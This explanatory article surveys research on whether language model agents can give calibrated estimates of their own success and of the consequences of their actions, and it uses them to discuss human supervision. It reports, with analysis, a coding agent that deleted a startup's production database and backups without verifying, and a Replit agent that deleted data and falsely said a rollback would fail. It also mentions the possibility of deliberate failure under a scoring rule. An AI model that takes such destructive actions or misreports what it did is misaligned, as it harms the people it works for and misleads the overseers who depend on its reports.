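# Can language model agents say how unsure they are about long-horizon consequences?

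## What does it mean for an agent to be well calibrated about consequences?

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to act in an environment over several steps and sees the results. It may edit files, query a database or book a flight. Its trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations on one attempt at a task. Many of an agent's actions have delayed effects, and some have irreversible ones, so people who delegate work to agents would like to know the probability that the work will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that whoever controls a running agent needs this probability to decide whether to let it continue, have it check something first, or pass the matter to a human.

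The simplest way to get a probability from an agent is to ask for one. The usual standard for judging its answers is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% should happen. An agent's probabilities can refer to several quite different events, and a real case helps to separate them.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's interface let one call wipe a storage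 volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production from staging (a test copy of the system). The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and had acted without understanding how Railway's volumes behave across environments. These gaps in checking and understanding were real, although the agent's account is generated text and may not describe what the model computed at the time.

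Before that call, an agent could have been unsure about four things:

| Object of uncertainty | In a case like PocketOS | When the answer becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Will the assigned job in staging get done? | At the end of the attempt, if a test for it exists |
| Hidden environment state | Does this volume also hold live data? Are the backups on it? | At once, if the agent looks in the right place |
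| Effect of the next action | Will the delete call remove a test volume only, or production data too? | Just after the call, if the tool's reply shows it |
| Later consequences | Can the company restore its data and go on serving customers? | Hours or days later, perhaps after the agent has stopped |

Hidden environment state here means facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe directly. The horizon is the number of steps between a statement or action and the outcome it concerns. It is one step for the effect of the next call and may be dozens for later consequences.

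The four are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance that the volume holds live data, and a delete call is certain to erase whatever the volume holds. Then the call has a 10% chance of erasing live data. If the volume does hold live data, and there is a 50% chance that the backups are on it too, the chance of losing both is 5%. An error in the 10% estimate therefore carries through to the 5%. But a task can succeed even when the run causes a loss like this. An agent might correctly put the chance of success at 95%, while the same run destroys something that the task's tests don't check.

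Agents can also be too pessimistic about consequences. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted data from user Jason Lemkin's production database, then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

### What the agent can and cannot see

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop in terms of actions A, observations O and an environment state E. At turn i, the model picks an action A<sub>i</sub>, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and observation. The action updates the state by a fixed rule. The environment then returns an observation O<sub>i</sub>, with probabilities that depend on the action and the new state. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer, the user ends the conversation, or the agent reaches the goal.

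The state in this scheme consists of the system's database and a log of everything the agent, the user and the tools have exchanged. The agent can read the whole log but sees only as much of the database as its tool calls return, so the state is partially observable. For example, an agent that books flights can read the customer's messages, but it has to query the airline's records and ask about any budget or dislike of layovers that the customer has not mentioned.

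In decision theory, an agent that can only partly observe its environment should maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states given the observations so far. In the standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent updates its belief after every observation and uses it to choose actions. A language model's construction doesn't guarantee that it maintains such a distribution, or that its stated percentages come from one.

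*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is missing knowledge that more data or computation could supply. The distinction matters because an agent should respond to an ambiguous request by asking the user, and to a missing fact by looking it up. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents, because an unreliable tool's output is noise to the agent, but the agent can often reduce that noise by calling the tool again or checking a different source. In a case like PocketOS, a read-only query about the volume might have resolved most of the important uncertainty. If an agent reports only that it is 80% confident, the user can't tell which remedy applies or whether there is one.

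### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers obtain confidence scores from language models in roughly four ways.

Verbal confidence is a probability or score that a model states in its output when asked how sure it is. Getting it takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, including those available only through a company's interface. But the method has little theory behind it, and Oh and colleagues argue that agents' long, noisy contexts inflate the stated confidence.

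A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might produce next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, so a model can spread its probability over many wordings of a claim even when its answers all agree. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by showing the model its own proposed answer and reading off the probability of the token "True", called P(True). Outsiders can't consistently get token probabilities from many of the strongest models.

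A third way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Ten samples take ten times the compute. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's database queries may differ in text but return the same result, while identical calls may return different results because the environment has changed in between. Agreement between the texts of two actions is therefore weak evidence that their effects agree. Sampling whole trajectories also requires a copy of the environment, because an action such as deleting a live database can't be repeated.

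A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as eventual success, from a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. Running a probe at every step takes little compute but requires access to the activations.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbal confidence, probes and sample agreement on factual and mathematical questions, using five small Qwen2.5 models. Probes and sample agreement were moderately consistent with each other in most settings. Raw verbal confidence was almost unrelated to either, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086.

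Confidence expressed in one format was also hardly related to confidence expressed in another. The models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet when a model gave a number of 90 or more, it still passed 27% of the time. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent, but checking this requires more than one prompt wording.

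### Measuring calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases where it states p. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a score ranks successes above failures, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the statements into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the statements.
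- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², the squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Take an agent that attempts ten tasks, states 80% each time, and completes four. All ten statements fall in one bin, where average confidence is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.4, so the ECE is 0.40. The Brier score is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40. Every success ties with every failure, and AUROC is 0.5. Now let the agent state 40% each time instead, or let it state 90% on the four tasks it completes and 70% on the six it fails:

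| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the four successes, 70% on the six failures | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The agent that always states 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check. The agent in the last row has the worst calibration of all, yet a supervisor who reviews everything it scores below 80% would catch every failure. Anyone who has seen enough of its record can also easily replace its 90% and 70% with more accurate numbers. Adjusting the constant 40% in this way wouldn't help rank the tasks, because they would all still have the same score.

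The Brier score depends on both properties. A decomposition from weather forecasting expresses it as a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating cases (resolution), plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. In the example, that last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the score of the constant 40% forecast. The constant 80% forecast adds a miscalibration penalty of 0.16. The agent in the last row has a miscalibration penalty of 0.298 and a resolution reward of 0.24.

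Recalibrated verbal confidence resembled the constant 40% in data from Ghosh and colleagues. On the 842 questions for which they had all three signals, its scores stayed close to the models' overall success rate of about 28%. It had a lower ECE than agreement between samples, 0.033 against 0.068, but sample agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method scores best. AUROC can mislead when researchers pool many tasks, because a score that only tracks how hard each task looks will rank attempts fairly well even though it doesn't reflect how a particular attempt is going. Within-task AUROC removes this problem by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same model at the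 same task.

### What is known about single answers

Early work on whether language models can report their own uncertainty concerned answers to questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence level after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The training label was the model's success rate on problems of that type. After training on addition and subtraction, the model gave usable confidence levels on unfamiliar problems with several correct answers. Their squared error, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 22, compared with 37 for the model's token probabilities and 34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence only matched the constant guess, and the token probabilities did better than both.

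Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that they were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt showed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened calibration. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". After training on trivia, these predictions still helped separate questions the model could answer from ones it could not in arithmetic, code and story completion, but they were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The researchers note in a footnote that such a predictor may be learning only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about the model itself. The same doubt applies equally to agents.

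By 2023 most people were using models that companies had trained further on human ratings, which tends to distort token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking such models to state their confidence often gave better-calibrated estimates than using their token probabilities. With ChatGPT on trivia questions, asking cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.07. Having the model list several candidate answers before giving its confidence generally helped further, while step-by-step reasoning did not. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, simply asking for confidence still gave an ECE of 0.39.

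In 2026 results, the best models did about as well as a careful person on some tests and were far from calibrated on others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time, and the worst scored 0.367.

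The tie with the human slightly overstates how well the models judged their own uncertainty. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 83% would have given it a score of about 0.143. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, for which the best constant gives 0.208. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score more. The benchmark's "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, are the most similar to an agent's hidden environment state. On these, the better models defaulted to 25% confidence and were somewhat underconfident, since they guessed right more often than that.

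Calibration looks worse on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions and reports root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. In late 2026 its top entry answered 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 39, and errors among the top ten ranged from 20 to 57. Models that answer fewer than one question in ten correctly have errors of roughly 70 to 89. There has been progress since OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which Scale found stated 93% confidence on average and was right 8% of the time. The test is harsh by design because it admitted only questions that had stumped several leading models, which favours questions where models are confidently wrong.

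Models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answered questions by working as agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers but was right on about 82% of them, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Small models are much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence, state a near-maximum level more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models give verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence than their predecessors did, but a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong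 far more often than its stated confidence implies.

### Why the single-answer results need not carry over

When a model names the capital of France and adds "95%", it is giving the probability that its answer is correct, which is already settled. An agent that states 95% halfway through a task is predicting an outcome that has not happened yet. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) marks this change by replacing P(IK), the probability that "I know", with P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", which covers a whole sequence of file edits, commands and test runs.

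Part of that sequence depends on the environment. Other people's systems determine whether a server responds, whether a search result is out of date, and whether a delete call asks for confirmation. A model might be perfectly calibrated about everything in its training data and still have no good basis for assigning probabilities to these events. Lin, Lan and colleagues argue that recalibrating or probing the model alone cannot measure uncertainty that arises outside it.

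The probability that an agent succeeds from a given point is an average over everything it might do next and everything the environment might return. Two agents with the same history, tools and information can therefore have different correct probabilities, for example if only one of them usually makes a backup before deleting data. To be calibrated about consequences, an agent has to predict its own behavior, including whether it will notice and repair a mistake. Stating the prediction can also change the outcome, because a stated "40%" becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next action and may lead it to check something it would otherwise have skipped.

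An agent that misreads a file at step 3 treats its misreading as fact at step 10, so failures at different steps are not independent, and well-calibrated confidence on each step does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence about the whole task. Long tasks also provide less feedback to learn from than quiz questions with an answer key, because the value of a single action may be unclear until the end, and a lost backup may go unnoticed until long after. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* observes that most earlier work that trained models for calibration by reinforcement learning used the correctness of single answers or single steps as its target.

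Kaddour and colleagues open with a failed software repair that illustrates the difficulty. Before any work began, an agent put the chance of success at 72%. Another agent, looking at the half-finished work, put it at 78%, and a reviewer of the finished patch put it at 92%. A further reviewer, told to look for bugs, still put it at 85%.

An agent that is well calibrated at 85% confidence still fails about 15% of the time, so judging its calibration takes results from many tasks, not one failure. Oh and colleagues studied agents on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in settings such as retail and telecoms. They averaged each agent's verbal confidence over its turns and checked how well the average separated successful conversations from failed ones. For GPT-4.1, now an old model, AUROC was 0.58 in retail and 0.69 in telecoms. For the newer Kimi-K2.5 it was 0.52 and 0.58, though Kimi-K2.5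 succeeded in 96.5% of the telecoms conversations, which leaves few failures to detect. Averages of token probabilities did no better overall.

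## Does calibration on each step give calibration on the whole task?

Consider a task of ten steps, every one of which has to go right. An agent gets each step right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence each time, so its confidence in the individual steps is perfectly calibrated. Its chance of completing the task still depends on whether its errors tend to fall in the same attempts:

| How the errors fall | Calculation | Chance that the task succeeds |
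|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.95<sup>10</sup> | 60% |
| Always together (5% of attempts go wrong at every step) | 1 − 0.05 | 95% |
| Never together (each failed attempt has exactly one error) | 1 − 10 × 0.05 | 50% |

In all three cases, an evaluator who checked each step would find that the agent stated 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time. Multiplying the ten confidences gives 60% in every case, which is right only if the errors are independent. They might be independent if each step queries a server that fails at random. Errors coincide if the agent misreads the request at the start and gets every step wrong as a result. It is harder to think of an agent whose errors never coincide, but one that became very careful after its first mistake would come close.

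### When multiplying works

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for whole trajectories. Let c<sub>t</sub> be the agent's confidence in step t, and let Y<sub>t</sub> be 1 if that step achieves its local goal and 0 if not. Let r<sub>t</sub> be the agent's stated probability, at step t, that the task will eventually succeed, and let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if not.

- Step-level calibration: Pr(Y<sub>t</sub> = 1 | c<sub>t</sub> = p) = p, for every p that the agent states.
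- Trajectory-level calibration: Pr(Y = 1 | r<sub>t</sub> = p) = p, for every p and for each step number t separately, among the attempts that reach step t.

Because trajectory-level calibration has to hold at each step number, underconfidence early in an attempt can't make up for overconfidence later.

Their proof that step-level calibration is not enough needs only two steps and a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and so does the task. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the task never does. An agent that states 50% at each step is calibrated in both cases, and the product of its confidences is 25% in both. For any two steps with success rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

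p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] √[p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)].

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact probability that the whole task succeeds if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. In the ten-step task, if errors always coincide, this conditional probability is 95% for the first step and 100% for the other nine, so the product is 95%. If errors never coincide, it falls from 95% on the first step to 91% on the tenth, and the product is 50%. An agent can't always condition its confidence in this way, because it may not know whether its earlier steps succeeded.

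Lin and colleagues also bound the error from multiplying the plain success rates p<sub>k</sub> in place of q<sub>k</sub>. Let R<sub>k−1</sub> be the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and let ρ<sub>k</sub> be the correlation between success at step k and success at every step before it. Then

q<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub> = ρ<sub>k</sub> √[p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>)] √[(1 − R<sub>k−1</sub>) / R<sub>k−1</sub>],

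and the total error is at most the sum of the sizes of these gaps from step 2 onwards. In the ten-step task with coinciding errors, every ρ<sub>k</sub> is 1 and every gap is 0.05. The nine gaps sum to 0.45, and the actual error is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The last factor in the formula grows as R falls, so even a weak correlation matters late in a long task. Unfortunately this also makes the bound useless there. With 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a constant correlation of about 0.13 already pushes it above 1, which is no bound at all.

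The bound assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, but real agents retry and repair. One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed after it, although nobody can observe that label during the run. This definition removes the case in which the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, but it does not remove the problem entirely, contrary to what Lin and colleagues argue. If both steps succeed on heads, the new labels are the same as the old ones, and the product is still 25% for a task that succeeds half the time.

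### How errors cluster in practice

A product of stated confidences can be wrong because the confidences are miscalibrated or because the steps are correlated. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions. On mathematics problems answered within one shared context, the product of its confidences averaged 84%, but the model answered all four correctly in only 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracies, which assumes the answers are independent, gives 37%. Overconfidence on single questions therefore added 47 points to the estimate, while correlation raised the true success rate by 5 points and so slightly narrowed the gap. In the other three conditions the correlations were close to zero, as expected for unrelated questions.

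Steps in a real task depend on each other more. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. The simulator's planner can compute how many steps remain to the goal, and they counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 62%, while multiplying the accuracies of the 20 steps gives 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%. Errors cluster, so multiplying step probabilities underestimates this agent's reliability even when each probability is accurate.

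Some of the clustering arises because some games are harder than others. The average correlation between a step and the steps before it was 0.079 over all games but 0.035 between attempts at the same game. The correlation also depends heavily on how a correct step is defined, and rose to 0.395 under the strictest definition, which required progress.

The ALFWorld results also test the assumption that one error is fatal. After its first error, Qwen3.5-9B recovered the lost progress in 60% of attempts but completed the task in only 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps it had used undoing the damage. The assumption is therefore not strictly true here, but it is nearly right about whether the model completes the task.

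### Adding up uncertainty instead

Oh and colleagues start from uncertainty, usually the negative logarithm of a probability or the average of that quantity (entropy). Logarithms turn products into sums. In their notation of actions A, observations O and environment states E, the uncertainty U of a trajectory of T turns is

U(trajectory) = U(E<sub>0</sub>, O<sub>0</sub>) + Σ<sub>i=1…T</sub> [U(A<sub>i</sub> | E<sub>i−1</sub>, O<sub>i−1</sub>) + U(O<sub>i</sub> | A<sub>i</sub>, E<sub>i</sub>)].

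The first term covers the task and the user's first request. Each turn then adds the uncertainty of the agent's action and of the reply from a user or tool. Every term is conditional on what came before, so the sum accounts for dependence between turns, as the q<sub>k</sub> do. Oh and colleagues show that most existing methods keep only part of this sum. Some add up only the action terms, some take the largest, and many take a weighted average, with equal weights or all the weight on the last turn.

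Even the full sum measures how hard the trajectory was to predict, not how likely the task was to fail. For example, an agent that has to look up three orders can do so in six equally good sequences, and choosing one at random adds uncertainty without making failure more likely. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem. They require a good score to show lower uncertainty on average for successful trajectories than for failed ones. This requirement concerns discrimination, and a score could meet it without providing a usable probability.

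The scores they tried on τ²-bench barely met even this requirement. They ran each of 114 retail and 114 telecoms tasks once per model, and at every turn asked the model for the probability that its current response or action was correct. They therefore compared the outcome with average confidence in single steps, which helps explain why verbal confidence predicted success so weakly. When they plotted uncertainty over the course of the conversations, the curves didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures. In telecoms, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than successful ones.

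Oh and colleagues think that averages fail because they treat all turns alike. A question to the user or a database query can remove uncertainty that an earlier turn introduced, so they sketch a score that subtracts the information gained at such turns. The replies are a further difficulty, because when the researchers used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the user's messages were, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model simulating the user.

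### Scoring a forecast at every step

A more direct approach is to ask the agent at each step for the probability that the whole task will succeed, then compare its answers with the outcome. This avoids having to combine step confidences or decide what counts as a correct step.

Lin and colleagues score such forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Each step at which the agent states a forecast is a checkpoint, and all checkpoints in an attempt share its final outcome. TC-ECE is ordinary ECE computed over the checkpoints from all attempts together. If bin m holds n<sub>m</sub> of the n checkpoints, with average forecast r̄<sub>m</sub> and success rate ȳ<sub>m</sub>, then

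TC-ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / n) · |ȳ<sub>m</sub> − r̄<sub>m</sub>|.

TC-ECE pools all step numbers, so errors at different stages can cancel. Suppose 80% of attempts succeed when the agent states 60% at step 1, but only 40% succeed when it states 60% at step 20. If the two cases are equally common, the 60% bin has a 60% success rate and the measured error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap for each step number. This is the average forecast at that step minus the success rate of the attempts that reached it, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

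Another weakness, which TC-ECE shares with ordinary ECE, is that an agent can score perfectly by always stating its overall success rate. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score without this weakness, the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS):

TPS = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> w<sub>t</sub> · S(r<sub>t</sub>, Y).

Here S is a score for a single forecast, such as the negative squared error −(r<sub>t</sub> − Y)², and higher is better. The weights w<sub>t</sub> are positive, and the evaluator sets them in advance. By default they are 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)), which gives earlier steps more weight. For three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

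The best strategy under this score is to state the honest probability at every step. Suppose that, given everything that has happened up to step t, the true chance of success is q and the agent states p. Its expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Stating 90% when the chance is 70% worsens the score by an average of 0.04 times that step's weight. Since the score adds up the steps separately, stating a false number at one step can't improve the score at another. The steps don't have to be independent, because the argument applies to each step given its own history.

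Combining the forecasts before scoring them loses this property. Raghu and colleagues give a two-step example in which the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second. An honest agent's average forecast is 60% or 40%, so a Brier score computed on the average penalizes it for being 10 points off. An agent that exaggerates at the second step, stating 90% or 10%, averages exactly 70% or 30% and scores better. If the evaluator takes the minimum forecast instead, the agent gains by stating 100% at the first step. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalize an honest agent, but it leaves the earlier forecasts unchecked.

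The proof treats the agent's behavior as fixed. If developers trained an agent on this score alone, it could do very well by failing on purpose and forecasting a 0% chance of success, so training would also have to reward success.

On 201 τ²-bench attempts by the model Gemma 4 31B, most stated confidences were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Raghu and colleagues recalibrated them using the outcomes of other attempts. AUROC fell by only 0.01, while the logarithmic version of TPS improved by 5.67, probably in large part because a logarithmic score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. But the recalibrated confidences beat a constant forecast equal to the agent's overall success rate by only 0.008, so once the overconfidence was removed, they contained almost no information about which attempts would succeed.

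Long tasks are also hard to evaluate because many attempts run out of steps before there is an outcome to score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 attempts that Raghu and colleagues analysed hit the step limit. These lasted 30 steps on average, compared with about 10 for the finished attempts, yet average stated confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Dropping the unfinished attempts probably leaves out the hardest part of the benchmark. The more accurate remedy is to estimate each unfinished attempt's chance of success, for instance by continuing it many times from where it stopped. Counting them all as failures takes less compute, but it is accurate only if almost none would have succeeded.

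### Does stated confidence add anything to the step number?

Lin and colleagues computed TC-ECE for four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles. At each step they could search for an article or give an answer, with a limit of six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had up to 50 steps in ALFWorld. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. In the table, the "early" gap for ALFWorld covers steps 1–10 and the "late" gap covers steps 41–50.

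| Task and model | Attempts | Average steps | Success rate | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 | 3.2 | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 2.7 | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 33.5 | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 38.3 | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in their attempts, and more so than at the start. Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA suggest how the gap arises. At step 1, its forecast was a 49% chance of success, and 66% of attempts succeeded. At step 6, its forecast was still 45%, but only 2 of the 15 attempts that reached that step succeeded. An attempt still running near the limit usually fails, and the model's forecasts hardly reflected this.

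Pooling forecasts from all steps hides how miscalibration changes over the course of a task. Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE of 0.125 on HotpotQA combines underconfidence at early steps with overconfidence at late ones. Recalibrating all its forecasts together cut the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks excellent, but the calibration gap at step 6 grew from 32 points to 41.

As a baseline, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts success from the step number alone. A supervisor could compute its prediction without asking the agent anything.

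| Task and model | TC-ECE: stated / step number | Brier score: stated / step number | AUROC: stated / step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.046 | 0.251 / 0.228 | 0.591 / 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.021 | 0.300 / 0.168 | 0.533 / 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.009 | 0.595 / 0.089 | 0.293 / 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number did better than stated confidence on all three measures for both models. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence ranked attempts slightly better than the step number did but gave slightly worse probabilities, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's attempts were so uniformly short that the step number distinguished successes from failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated confidence ranked attempts better, but its calibration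 error was 0.248, more than 0.2 higher than the step number's.

The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers fitted the baseline, but not the agents' forecasts, to outcomes from the same benchmark. Recalibration removes that advantage, and it brought the ALFWorld forecasts level with the baseline on TC-ECE, but they still ranked attempts worse. These AUROCs also pool many tasks, so separating easy chores from hard ones raises the step number's score. Attempts at the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while attempts at the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A within-task AUROC would measure how well either signal separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

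Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence tended to be higher at checkpoints in attempts that failed than in attempts that succeeded. The gaps imply that its average forecast rose from roughly 60% over the first ten steps to more than 83% over the last ten, while the attempts still running were less and less likely to succeed. Recalibration brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by changing nearly every forecast to the same number, about 11%.

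The ALFWorld agents' stated confidence in single actions was too low, while their forecasts for the whole task were too high. Qwen3.5-9B's step confidence was 22.5 points too low over the first ten steps and 31.1 points too low over the last ten, when its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. The agent would have seemed too cautious to anyone who checked only its step confidence. The running product of these step confidences had an AUROC of 0.732 and ranked attempts about as well as the step number did. That may have little to do with the agent's judgment, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step and so partly reflects the number of steps.

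The study tested its only frontier model, Gemini, on just the short task, and the long-horizon results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Stronger models may well do better over 50 steps.

### The chance of failure does not settle when to intervene

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast leaves open whether a supervisor should step in. Lin and colleagues, following earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, define the intervention advantage of an action i, such as stopping the agent or asking the user a question, as

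A<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) = E[U | do i, h<sub>t</sub>] − E[U | continue, h<sub>t</sub>].

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to step t, and U now stands for the value of the result, not for uncertainty. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, two attempts each have a 30% chance of failing, and a human check reduces the value by 0.05. In the first attempt, the agent has opened the wrong file, and a check would raise the chance of success from 70% to 95%. The advantage of checking is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. In the second, the agent has already sent an email to the wrong person, and a check would not change the chance of success, so the advantage is −0.05. A rule that intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 25% would check both attempts.

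Intervening can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examined the effect of having a second language model act as a critic and correct an agent mid-task. The corrections lowered the success rate of agents that usually succeeded, sometimes catastrophically. They slightly helped agents that usually failed, but even an idealized critic raised the success rate by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The results depended less on how accurately the critic predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to being interrupted. The researchers advise running a small pilot before using such a critic, to count how many failing attempts it rescues and how many otherwise successful ones it derails.

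## Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

Coding tasks suit this question because hidden tests show whether each attempt worked. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them in runs of up to about 15 minutes. Another instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the project's history but not run code or change anything.

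The experiment measures how well a model judges work done by the same kind of model. The researchers asked for estimates at three stages. Before the work, the estimator had only the task description and the code. During the work, it also had the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it had the finished patch, which is the agent's proposed set of code changes.

| Model | True success rate | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work |
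|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The errors also tended toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

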